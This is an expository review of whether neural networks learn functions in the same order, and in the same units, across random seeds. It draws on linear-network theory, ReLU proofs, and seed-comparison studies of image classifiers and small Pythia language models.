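The matrix W₁ᵀW₁ changes at the rate (W₂W₁)ᵀE + Eᵀ(W₂W₁), and W₂W₂ᵀ changes at the rate E(W₂W₁)ᵀ + (W₂W₁)Eᵀ. So the starting values of W₂W₁, W₁ᵀW₁ and W₂W₂ᵀ, together with C, determine how all three matrices change and therefore how the network behaves throughout training. These matrices are invariant under rotations of the hidden space.

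Two seeds give W₁ᵀW₁ different starting values, but the difference is small in a wide layer. Each diagonal entry is a sum of squared weights, one for each of the n hidden units. If the weights are independent Gaussians, the standard deviation of this sum is √(2/n) times its average, which is 25 per cent for 32 units and 6 per cent for 512. But each hidden unit starts in an unrelated direction in every run.

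*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) analyses how a random start leads to regular learning curves. The outgoing weights start at zero, and the incoming weights start as a random matrix with perpendicular columns, multiplied by a small factor set by ρ. At first the loss barely changes and the output stays near zero, but the network's directions turn towards the modes of the data. The strengths then grow over a time proportional to ln(1/ρ). In the limit of small ρ, by time τ ln(1/ρ) the network has learned every mode stronger than 1/(2τ) and none of the weaker ones. For example, a mode of strength 3 appears at τ = 1/6 and a mode of strength 1 at τ = 1/2.

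Under substantial assumptions, Martin and colleagues prove the order claim with probability one over the random start, and the formula doesn't depend on the seed. The theorem requires whitened inputs, two linear layers, continuous training and weights that shrink towards zero, and a layer can't learn more modes than it has units.

Whitening the inputs seems to matter most for the order. Martin and colleagues point out that when inputs are correlated, the dynamics depend on the input correlation matrix as well as on C, and the two matrices generally have different directions. The spectrum of C then no longer determines the order in advance, and the order "may depend on the trajectory itself".

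### From saddle to saddle

The equation da/dt = 2a(s − a) also explains the staircase shape of the loss curve. A mode stops changing when a is 0 or s, so with strengths 3 and 1, training would stop at four combinations: (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1). Only (3, 1) is a minimum. The other three are *saddle points*, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. A small start puts the network close to (0, 0), where the loss is 5 (half the sum of the squared strengths). The network stays near this point until the strong mode has grown, then moves close to (3, 0), where the loss is 0.5. It stays there until the weak mode has grown, and ends at (3, 1) with a loss of 0. No run in which both modes have comparable small starts goes near (0, 1). Researchers call this pattern *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, and in this example the sequence of saddles the network visits gives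 the order in which it learns the modes.

Each entry in the list stands for infinitely many settings of the weights. Every rotation R gives a different version of (3, 0), in which the one mode learned so far points along a different direction of the hidden space. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) groups together all the stationary points of a linear network that have the same loss. The members of a group differ mainly by a change of basis in the hidden layers, and the starting weights determine which member a run converges to. Two runs can therefore pass through the same groups in the same order but reach a different member of each.

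The staircase depends on the network starting close to zero. Wendin and Altafini summarise earlier results that a network which starts far from zero learns all its modes at the same time, and faster. By the formula for balanced starts, the order of the modes can then depend on the threshold for counting a mode as learned. If both modes begin at 0.5, the mode of strength 1 is at half strength before training begins, while the mode of strength 3 reaches half strength at time 0.27. The weaker mode therefore comes first if the threshold is half strength, but second if it is 90 per cent.

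In deeper networks, small starts make the onset times more sensitive to differences between seeds. In a two-layer linear network, doubling a₀ brings every onset forward by about ln 2/(2s), whatever a₀ was. Martin and colleagues note that with L weight layers, where L is more than 2, a balanced and already aligned mode needs a time of order ρ^(−(L−2)/2) to grow. With four layers that is 1/ρ, so doubling ρ halves the waiting time. Differences between seeds in the size of the start then change the onsets in proportion rather than only logarithmically.

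### A toy model with a race between units

In the linear network, no single unit has to represent a whole mode. Nonlinear neurons often do specialise, and then a race between them determines both which unit learns a function and when that learning begins. The following model isn't derived from any particular network, but it keeps the important parts.

Let F and G be two functions with strengths 2 and 1. Each depends on one direction in the input space. The *overlap* c of a unit with a function is the cosine between the unit's incoming weights and that direction, so a random unit starts with a small overlap. Suppose that the overlap grows according to

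dc/dt = sc².

The solution is c(t) = c₀/(1 − sc₀t), which grows slowly at first and then goes to infinity at time 1/(sc₀). An overlap can't exceed 1, so the model breaks down by then, and we can take 1/(sc₀) as the time at which the unit has learned the function. The unit with the largest initial overlap, c_max, learns it first. Suppose that once a unit has learned F, F no longer contributes to the error and the other units stop moving towards it. Then F appears at time 1/(sc_max).

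Here are two runs with four units each.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Learned by | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, overlap with F | 0.004 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.017 | unit 2 | 20 |
| Run 1, overlap with G | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.002 | unit 3 | 40 |
| Run 2, overlap with F | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.022 | unit 4 | 22.7 |
| Run 2, overlap with G | 0.028 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.019 | unit 1 | 35.7 |

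In run 1, unit 4 comes second to unit 2 in learning F. When unit 2 finishes at time 20, unit 4 has only reached an overlap of 0.053, so unit 2's moderate advantage at the start has become decisive. The network learns F before G in both runs, but the unit that learns each function differs between runs.

When a network starts to learn a function depends on the size of the largest initial overlap between any unit and that function's direction. Reordering the units changes which unit has the largest overlap, and therefore which unit learns the function, but not the size of that overlap. The largest overlap also varies much less between seeds than the overlaps of individual units do. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, the overlap of a random unit with a fixed direction is roughly Gaussian with a typical size of 0.01. The largest of 100 such overlaps averages about 0.025, with a standard deviation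 of about 0.004, while the overlap of a particular unit, such as unit 2, could start almost anywhere between −0.02 and 0.02.

G appears before F only if the largest overlap with G is more than twice the largest overlap with F. If the overlaps with F and G are independent, and we ignore the rare runs in which one unit has the largest overlap with both, this happens in about 0.2 per cent of runs with 100 units. With 10 units the largest overlap varies more, and G comes first in about 12 per cent of runs. The wider layer makes the order more reliable, but it lowers the chance that two runs learn F in the same unit from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100.

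A similar race appears in proofs about *tensor PCA*, the problem of finding directions hidden in a noisy array of numbers with three or more indices. With three indices, an estimate's early growth toward a hidden direction is proportional to the square of its overlap with that direction, as in the toy model. *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA* (2024) proves that, with enough samples, training recovers all the hidden directions up to a permutation, so the first estimate need not find the first direction. Its companion, *Permutation recovery of spikes in noisy high-dimensional tensor estimation* (2024), describes how the starting weights determine which estimate finds which direction. The procedure uses a table with a row for each estimate, a column for each hidden direction, and a score in each cell that depends on the initial overlap and the strength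 of the direction. It pairs the row and column of the largest score, removes both, and repeats. The directions emerge in the order in which they are paired.

In the first run of the toy example, the largest score is 2 × 0.025 = 0.05, so unit 2 learns F. With unit 2 and F removed, the largest remaining score is 0.025, so unit 3 learns G. If unit 2 had also scored highest for G, it would already have been taken, and the next best unit would have learned G later.

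These proofs concern estimation problems, not trained networks, but there is a similar result for shallow networks. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) analyzes a network learning a target built from many separate directions. When the weights start small, the neurons hardly affect each other. Once one neuron closely matches a direction, that direction drops out of the loss, so the remaining neurons can converge to others. The network learns the directions one after another, and the initial overlaps again determine which neuron learns which direction.

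### What a reproducible order requires

The linear network and the race have enough in common to suggest when the order claim should hold.

The course of learning has to depend only on invariant quantities. Equivariant training ensures this for relabelling. Gradient descent also ensures it for rotations, but Adam generally doesn't. The invariant quantities that matter also have to start at nearly the same values in every run. In the examples, they were the starting strengths of the modes, the sums over hidden units in W₁ᵀW₁ and the largest overlaps. A sum or maximum over many units is fairly stable across seeds, even though the individual units start differently. Finally, the strengths of the functions have to be far enough apart that the remaining differences between starts can't reverse the order. These strengths come from the data, so two runs on the same training set share them. Random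 batches also disturb learning because each gives a slightly different estimate of C, but small learning rates average out much of this variation.

When two strengths are nearly tied, the initial weights determine which function is learned first. In the linear network, a mode of strength 2.9 is learned before one of strength 3 if it starts only 26 per cent higher. In the toy model with 100 units and strengths of 2 and 1.9, G comes first in roughly 40 per cent of runs. Symmetric data can produce an exact tie. If the target is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) and exchanging x₁ and x₂ leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, then every run that learns ReLU(x₁) first has an equally likely mirror image that learns ReLU(x₂) first. The order of those two functions is then as arbitrary as the numbering of the units. In a linear network with two equal strengths, even the modes are not unique, because any rotation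 of the pair gives an equally valid singular value decomposition. The order can still be reproducible at a coarser level, for example if both tied functions always come before a third, much weaker one.

Near-ties between mode strengths also slow down the silent phase. In the analysis by Martin and colleagues, the squared error in the leading directions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2gt), where g is the gap between the weakest mode inside the leading group and the strongest mode outside it. For strengths 3 and 1, the gap is 2 and this factor falls to 0.02 by t = 1. For strengths 3 and 2.9, the gap is 0.1 and the same drop takes until t = 20. In very large networks whose strengths form a continuous range, there are no gaps, and the separate steps of the loss curve merge into a smooth descent. Stronger modes are still learned before weaker ones, but neighbouring modes no longer have clearly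 separate onsets.

### What the proofs for nonlinear networks establish

A network that learns in steps does not necessarily take the same steps in every run, as the most complete result for ReLU networks shows. In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) prove that a two-layer ReLU network jumps from saddle to saddle and that one new neuron becomes active at each jump. They assume that the training inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights start equally large, that the starting scale α shrinks towards zero, and that no two neurons tie for the next jump.

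They also give a procedure that computes the sequence of saddles and the jump times without training the network. It needs the data and the initial weights. At a random start, a ReLU neuron responds to about half the examples and outputs 0 for the rest. Each neuron can help to fit only those examples that it responds to at the start and whose label has the same sign as its outgoing weight. While a neuron is still tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of

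√(sum of the squared labels of its unfitted examples) / (number of training examples).

In the limit of small α, the neuron becomes active at a time proportional to ln(1/α). It then fits all its remaining examples at once, those examples drop out of the other neurons' sums, and the process continues among those neurons.

A small case shows how the seed affects the order. It has four examples, with the labels 4, 3, 2 and 1, and two neurons with positive outgoing weights.

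| | Neuron | Examples it responds to (by label) | Growth rate | Jump time, in units of ln(1/α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | first to jump | 4 and 3 | 5/4 = 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Seed 1 | second to jump | 2 and 1 | √5/4 = 0.56 | 1.79 |
| Seed 2 | first to jump | 4 and 2 | √20/4 = 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Seed 2 | second to jump | 3 and 1 | √10/4 = 0.79 | 1.26 |

With seed 1 the network fits the example labelled 3 before the one labelled 2, and with seed 2 it fits them in the opposite order. Both runs learn in two steps, and the step that begins with the largest label comes first in both. But the examples fall into different groups, and no relabelling of neurons can turn one history into the other. The list of examples that each neuron responds to is an invariant quantity, as defined earlier, if we ignore how the neurons are numbered, and it differs between the seeds. Town and colleagues tested their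 predictions on six neurons and 64 perpendicular examples, and the loss dropped at the computed times. This confirms the procedure for a given start, but the order can still differ between starts.

The order is also fixed in one case of the same procedure. If some neuron responds to every example with a positive label and has a positive outgoing weight, it grows at the fastest rate possible for that sign. The same is true of a neuron that responds to every example with a negative label and has a negative outgoing weight. If the layer contains both, the network learns in two jumps, one for all the positive examples and one for all the negative ones, and the labels alone determine which comes first. Adding more neurons doesn't change this. But a layer is likely to contain such neurons only if its width is around 2ⁿ for n examples, which is about 10¹⁹ for 64 examples. Extreme width thus makes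 the starting conditions the same for every seed, as it did for the largest overlaps in the toy model, but the width required here is far too large to be practical.

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, come closer to a general separation of label and order in nonlinear networks. They study a limit in which the layers train one at a time from very small weights. For small enough times, after setting aside a simple linear part, the incoming weights of a layer are approximately

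W(t) ≈ W(0)V × exp(cΛt)Vᵀ.

The matrix V contains the eigenvectors of a matrix that averages the products of pairs of the layer's inputs, with each training example weighted by its label. Λ contains the corresponding eigenvalues, which measure how useful each eigenvector's direction is for predicting the label. The first factor, W(0)V, gives each neuron a random mixture of these directions, which depends on the seed and stays constant over time. The second factor amplifies the directions and is the same for all neurons except for the coefficient c, which varies randomly between neurons and can be positive or negative. With ct = 3, a direction with eigenvalue 2 grows by a factor of about 400 and one with eigenvalue 1 by a factor of about 20. Which directions stand out first therefore depends on the data, while the seed affects how they are distributed across neurons. In neurons with negative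 c, directions with negative eigenvalues grow instead, so across the whole layer the directions that grow fastest are those whose eigenvalues have the largest absolute values.

The inputs to deeper layers depend on the random weights below them. Dandi and colleagues prove that the selected features converge to fixed limits as the layers become wide, so wide networks again meet the requirement that different seeds provide nearly the same starting conditions. They propose the approximation as a hypothesis about deep learning in general. As a first check, they compared a procedure based on it with layer-by-layer gradient descent on photographs of animals and vehicles. Their procedure made fewer errors when there were few examples and little training time. This supports the view that the approximation captures a useful way to find features, but it doesn't test whether ordinary networks learn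 those features in the predicted order.

For deep networks that train all their layers together, no proof covers the whole course of training. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, analyse networks near saddle points where some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They prove that a network which starts close enough to such a point stays near it for a long time, while the small weights stay small and settle into a direction. For the first stage of training, near zero, their earlier work shows that several final directions can be possible and that the initial direction decides between them. In experiments the network then approached another saddle point with a similar structure, and they argue that a new group of neurons becomes active at each saddle point. Even a proof for the entire sequence would not show that the order is the same in every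 run. That would also require proving that different seeds lead to directions that differ only by relabelling the neurons, or at least to directions that implement the same functions.

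## How reproducible is the order in trained networks?

The proofs cover linear networks and simplified shallow ones, so only repeated training can show whether larger networks also learn in a reproducible order. An experimenter can train a network several times, record what each run gets right at each checkpoint, and compare the records without looking inside the network.

### Image classifiers

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) did this for image classifiers in *Let's Agree to Agree*. They trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They also trained 20 copies of VGG-19, an older design, on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The copies in each group differed only in their seeds.

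For each image they calculated the share of copies that classified it correctly after a given number of epochs (passes through the training data). They call this share the *TP-agreement*, where TP stands for true positive. If 18 of the 27 copies recognise a photograph of a hamster after epoch 5, its TP-agreement is 18/27, or 0.67. Unlike accuracy, which averages over images for one network, TP-agreement averages over networks for one image.

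For comparison, they simulated classifiers that had the same accuracy as the real ones but got images right independently of each other. At 50 per cent accuracy, most images score close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/27), or about 0.10. The chance that all 27 copies get a particular image right is less than one in a hundred million. The scores form a single peak, which moves towards 1 as accuracy improves.

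In the real networks, the share of copies that classified each image correctly had two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. After a few epochs, and often after just one, nearly all the copies classified the same small set of images correctly and got the rest wrong. Further training moved images from the lower peak to the upper one. Networks rarely misclassify an image once they have learned it, so the copies must have learned the images in much the same order.

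Hacohen and colleagues then averaged each image's score over all epochs, so images that the networks learn earlier have higher averages. Between two separate groups of 13 ResNet-50s, these averages had a correlation of 0.99. But averaging over 13 runs hides much of the difference between single runs. If each run departs from the common order independently, a correlation of 0.99 between the groups corresponds to about 0.88 between two single runs.

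*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports a similar figure for two runs on a synthetic task, one with all types of example equally common and one with very unequal frequencies. The relative positions of examples in the two learning orders had a correlation of 0.87 across the 5,955 test examples that both models learned during the observed period. The agreement was weaker for examples learned late in training.

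In the image experiments, different architectures also learned images in a similar order. ResNet-50's order had a correlation of 0.97 with DenseNet's and 0.87 with AlexNet's, although AlexNet misclassifies 45 per cent of the test images and ResNet-50 only 24 per cent. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others. Networks trained on different random parts of a training set also learned a common test set in nearly the same order, so the order depends little on the particular training images.

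### Data without a shared order

Hacohen and colleagues found no natural dataset on which the order differed between runs, but they constructed artificial ones on which it did. They trained 100 small convolutional networks on striped patches from 12 overlapping classes, which differed in colour and stripe direction. The scores formed one broad peak for most of training, and two peaks partly reappeared only at the end, on the test images. They also trained 100 fully connected networks to separate two heavily overlapping Gaussian clouds, and these networks behaved much like the simulated independent classifiers.

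The third experiment used photographs of small mammals with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised all the training labels, but their accuracy on new photographs stayed at chance, and the scores had a single peak throughout. The measure of two-peakedness is 0 for a perfectly two-peaked distribution and 2 for a Gaussian. It never exceeded 0.22 with the correct labels, and never fell below 1.07 on the training images with shuffled labels.

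This experiment is the most informative of the three because it kept the same photographs and type of network and changed only the relation between images and labels, which removed the shared order. The result fits the condition that functions must differ clearly in strength for their order to recur. With random labels, no simple pattern explains the labels of many images, so little makes one group of images much easier to learn than another.

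The data alone do not determine the order either. Hacohen and colleagues also trained AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding simple ones step by step, on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The order in which it learned the images had a correlation of only 0.35 with the neural networks' order. When they gave AdaBoost features from a previously trained network instead of pixels, it became much more accurate, but the correlation fell to 0.05. So the images that neural networks learn first are not easy for every learning method.

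### An order of examples is not an order of functions

The claim is that networks learn functions in the same order, but these experiments compare the order in which networks learn individual examples. One function can affect thousands of examples, and a network can often classify an example correctly using any of several functions.

Suppose the task is to recognise cows. Function F detects grass and function G detects the outline of a cow, and either is enough for a correct answer. Run 1 learns F first and run 2 learns G first.

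| Test images | Number | Run 1, after learning F | Run 2, after learning G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in full view, on grass | 45 | right | right |
| Cow in full view, on a beach | 5 | wrong | right |
| Cow half hidden, on grass | 5 | right | wrong |
| Cow half hidden, on a beach | 45 | wrong | wrong |

Both runs get half the images right, and they agree on 90 of the 100, while independent classifiers with this accuracy would agree on about 50. The runs learned F and G in opposite orders, but the difference could show only on the ten images that separate the two functions, so the test would suggest a shared order.

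Runs can also learn the same function while differing on individual examples. If the two Gaussian clouds differ only in their centres, the best classifier needs only one direction in the input space, so there is a single function to learn. But when the clouds overlap heavily, many points lie close to the boundary, and small differences between runs determine which of these points each network gets right.

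The simulated classifiers are also a weak standard of comparison, because all images are equally difficult for them. Suppose half the images are easy and half are hard, and every network has a 95 per cent chance of getting each easy image right and a 5 per cent chance for each hard one. The scores then form two peaks even if the networks have nothing else in common. If runs learn examples in the same order, that is good evidence that they share a ranking of difficulty. It is evidence that they learn functions in the same order only to the extent that each function has examples the network can't get right without that function.

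### Fifty runs of small language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine new training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original runs, this makes ten seeds per size and fifty runs in all, each 143,000 steps long.

The models agreed only moderately on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's multiple-choice answers with those of the seed 0 run and measured the agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of them. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models start by giving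 the same wrong default answers, so the early peak is probably not a sign of shared learning.

The timing of broader improvements was much more regular. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read seven kinds of linguistic information from the models' internal vectors, including parts of speech, named entities and sentiment. The probes' scores began to improve around step 1,000 of the models' training and mostly levelled off around step 10,000, and the curves were similar across seeds. All seven kinds improved during roughly the same period, so this result is better evidence that the seeds share a timetable than that they learn in the same order.

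They also grouped the checkpoints of each model size into five states, using statistics of the weights such as their overall size and variance. These statistics do not depend on how the hidden units are numbered. In 48 of the 50 runs, the model passed through the states in a fixed sequence without returning to an earlier one. The table gives the average step of each state change and its spread across seeds.

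| Model size | First change | Second change | Third change | Fourth change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M, without two outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

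For the four smaller sizes, the steps vary little compared with the gaps between them. This is weaker evidence for the order claim than it appears, because the states describe weights rather than functions. All the runs follow the same learning-rate schedule, and if the size of the weights drifts steadily during training, the states would appear in the same order whatever the network was learning.

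The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model. Both had sudden spikes in the loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. They also entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth and later fell back to an earlier state. These changes in the weights appeared long before accuracy dropped. The other eight runs at this size were also less consistent than the smaller models, and van der Wal and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The collection has no models larger than 410 million weights, so we can't tell from these runs whether irregular training becomes more common in larger models.

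*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used the same runs to estimate how much individual training examples contribute at different stages. The kinds of text that supplied the examples with the largest and smallest contributions changed during training, and the broad transitions were similar across seeds, except in seed 3 of the 410M model, where learning failed. In 160M runs that varied the starting weights and the data order separately, the transitions were highly consistent when only the starting weights changed, and data order seemed to cause somewhat more variation. The effect of data order matters for the order claim because the proofs about small starting weights mostly leave out the effect of random batches.

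### Stages of development

Another approach is to divide training into stages and check whether the same stages appear in every run. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this with the *local learning coefficient*. Roughly, this number is lower when there are more ways to change the weights slightly without increasing the loss. Reordering the hidden units does not change it, so it can be used to compare runs without matching their units. Hoogland and colleagues estimated it throughout training and placed a boundary between stages wherever its curve levelled off.

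In one study, a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights went through five stages in the main training run. In the first 900 steps, it learned which tokens often follow each other. By step 6,500, it had learned common longer sequences and begun to use the position of tokens. It then developed attention heads that look at the previous token. By step 17,000, it had formed *induction heads*, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the token that followed it will come next again. No significant changes were found in the fifth stage.

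The first four stages appeared in all five seeds, but in three of them the last stage split into two. A second model with about 50,000 weights, trained on small regression problems, went through the same five stages in all five of its seeds, with very little variation.

These comparisons cover the curve of the learning coefficient, while the detailed analysis of what the model learned in each stage comes from the main run. The numbering of the stages can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because stage 1 comes before stage 2 in every seed by definition. The comparisons show that the curve rises and falls in a similar sequence across seeds. To confirm that every seed learns common token pairs before induction, an experimenter would have to test both functions in each seed. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that the sequence is universal.

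Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four seeds of the same small language model. For each token in a text, they estimated how strongly the prediction of that token depends on each of the 16 attention heads. They then drew a map on which tokens with similar lists of these 16 numbers, called *susceptibilities*, lie close together. The map depends on the distances between the lists, which would not change if the heads were reordered.

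All four seeds produced maps with the same overall shape. Tokens that complete a repeated sequence separated from the others, and tokens that follow a long run of spaces formed a group that stuck out, which Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". The boundaries between stages differed slightly between seeds.

The seeds differed most in how the spacing fin formed. In seeds 1 and 2, a cluster of space tokens first broke away from the main group. In seed 1, it later rejoined the group to form the fin. In seeds 3 and 4, the cluster did not break away, but the fin was still there at the end. Two runs can therefore reach a similar result by different routes, which a comparison of final checkpoints alone would have missed. Wang and colleagues examined only seed 1 closely and do not know what caused the difference. The maps are also approximate, since the method used to draw them can distort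 large distances.

### Measuring the order of onsets

To test the order claim directly, researchers need to choose several functions, find the onset of each one in every run, and measure how well the orders agree. One common measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)),

where m is the number of functions and d is the difference between a function's ranks in the two runs. For example, suppose functions A to E have the following onsets.

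| Function | Run 1, onset | Run 1, rank | Run 2, onset | Run 2, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1,500 | 1 |
| B | 2,000 | 2 | 2,500 | 2 |
| C | 4,000 | 3 | 9,000 | 4 |
| D | 9,000 | 4 | 7,000 | 3 |
| E | 20,000 | 5 | 40,000 | 5 |

Only C and D change places, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 0.9, even though run 2 takes twice as long to learn E. Two random orders of five functions have a correlation of at least 0.9 in 5 out of 120 cases. With only three functions, two random orders match perfectly one time in six, so a test needs more than a few functions.

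Few studies, if any, have published such a correlation for the onsets of functions across seeds of the same network. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) proposes that different models' onset orders agree more than chance would predict, but this hypothesis is about models in general, not seeds specifically. *Logic Before Language* (2026) calculates rank correlations between the orders in which models acquire tasks, but these models all start from the same seed and differ in the synthetic data they saw before ordinary text.

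*What do Language Models Learn and When?* also proposes that a task should emerge no later than the tasks built on it. If function G can only work by using the output of function F, then F comes first in every run, whatever the starting weights. If each function in a set depends on the one before it, only one order is possible, so the rank correlation between runs would always be 1. A useful test therefore also needs functions that could plausibly appear in either order.

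The closest evidence comes from *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), which trained models of six sizes with three seeds each. It counted a task as acquired once accuracy stayed at 50 per cent or more for three consecutive checkpoints. When the hard tasks were acquired typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but in every seed the easy tasks came early and the hard ones late. This supports a reproducible order between two broad groups of tasks, but it doesn't show that individual tasks are learned in a fixed order.

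Some functions do not appear in every run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) includes an experiment comparing ordinary training with two kinds of preliminary training on synthetic data, using four seeds for each. Within 5,000 steps, the ability to identify the indirect object of a sentence emerged in only one seed, under one of the synthetic conditions. Runs varied so much that, according to the paper, it is hard to draw conclusions from four seeds. A function that hasn't appeared by the end of training has no onset time, so researchers have to decide how to rank it. If they leave it out, they may discard the runs that differ most.

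*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) found this kind of variation in models that learn to generate strings of bits obeying a parity rule, which constrains whether the number of 1s in each group is even or odd. With groups of four bits, models trained from different seeds learned the rule at nearly the same time. Groups of six were close to the limit of what the models could learn. In one such setting, a GPT-style model began to learn the rule anywhere between about 2,000 and 20,000 steps, depending on the seed. A diffusion transformer, which generates data by gradually removing noise, learned the rule in two of three runs and began to memorise the training data in the third. Earlier and later phases of training were more stable. The learning order can therefore be reproducible for most of a model's functions but not for those it can barely learn.

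PolyPythias would allow a more direct test, because its ten seeds give 45 pairs of runs to compare at each model size. But the spacing of its checkpoints would limit the test's precision. Earlier studies cited by van der Wal and colleagues found that several kinds of specialised attention head appear in Pythia between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. The public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart in this period, so functions that appear between the same two checkpoints could not be ordered.

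## Does the same function appear in the same place?

To test both claims on the same runs, an experimenter has to record the training step at which each function appears and the unit that carries it. Most studies that do this follow attention heads, because a head's behaviour is easy to read. For each token in a text, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and passes on information from each in proportion to its weight. These weights form a table called the head's *attention pattern*, whose rows and columns are the tokens of the text. Experimenters can therefore compare patterns from different runs on the same text directly, even though head numbers don't correspond across runs.

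### Heads that attend to the previous token

One of the simplest patterns is to attend to the token just before the current one. The experiment in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* followed this function in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, at 16 checkpoints. The test material was ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. If A(i, j) is the weight that a head gives to token j when it processes token i, the head's score on a sentence of n tokens is

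(A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)) / (n − 1).

Suppose a head processes "She liked the lamb" and gives the previous token a weight of 0.9 at "liked", 0.8 at "the" and 0.7 at "lamb". Its score is the average, 0.8. A head that spreads its weight evenly would score 0.36 on this sentence, and 0.14 on a sentence of 20 tokens.

The highest score among a model's heads began to rise around step 1,000, when the model had read about 2 billion tokens. The timing was so similar across all 36 runs that a single smooth curve of score against training step accounted for 95 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.95). In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

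An R² of 0.95 is easier to reach than it seems, because every run starts low and ends high, so any curve that rises at about the right time explains most of the variation. The onset is better evidence because the fitted curve places it between steps 512 and 2,000, a narrow range in a run of 143,000 steps.

The heads' positions agreed much less. In the 14M model, which has six layers of four heads, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, relative depth matched only weakly, though the score tended somewhat to peak in the middle layers.

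The highest score in the model doesn't depend on how the heads are numbered, so it can agree across seeds even though the head numbers are arbitrary. The layer is not arbitrary in the same way, so if one seed has its head in layer 3 and another has it in layer 4, the learned networks are different even if their scores rise at the same step.

*Start Making Sense(s)* describes a related function that also developed at similar times but in different layers across seeds. The researchers used sentences with ambiguous words, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and measured how strongly each head attended from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In all nine Pythia-14M seeds, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the model's ability to separate the two meanings improved at similar checkpoints. The head that attended most strongly was in layer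 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

If the split is five seeds to four, 16 of the 36 pairs of seeds (44 per cent) share a layer. Since each layer has four interchangeable heads, the chance that two seeds share the exact head is only 11 per cent. If every layer were equally likely, these figures would be 17 and 4 per cent.

The two experiments do not independently confirm each other. They use the same seeds of the 14M model, and in the original ambiguity sentences the deciding word always comes directly before the ambiguous one, so any previous-token head scores highly on both tests. The researchers checked this in the main Pythia-14M run by inserting extra words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of their two candidate heads still attended to "friendly", but the other attended mostly to "of". In the main run, switching off these two heads also impaired the model's handling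 of ambiguous words more than switching off two others in the same layer. The comparison across seeds covers only attention patterns, so it doesn't establish that the corresponding heads in the other seeds perform the same function.

### Five kinds of correspondence

A head in one run can resemble a head in another run in some ways but not others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* proposes five kinds of correspondence. The last column of the table adds how the network's symmetries affect each one.

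| Kind | What the two runs share | Effect of the symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some head in each run passes the same test | None |
| Positional | The heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Layers are comparable, head numbers within a layer are not |
| Developmental | The heads appear after a similar amount of training | None |
| Relational | The heads interact with other components in the same way, for example an induction head that relies on a previous-token head | None, if functions and not numbers identify the components |
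| Configurational | The heads' weights or activations occupy the same region of space | The coordinates can differ arbitrarily, so a comparison needs invariant quantities or an alignment |

The claim about order requires developmental correspondence for several functions at once, and the claim about units concerns positional correspondence at its finest level. Under the proposal, two heads need only functional correspondence to count as the same, but other kinds of correspondence make the identification more convincing. Induction heads do well on four of the five kinds. Heads that pass the functional test appear in models of many sizes, develop along similar trajectories, work together with previous-token heads, and tend to occur at similar relative depths.

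### The block recurs and the head number does not

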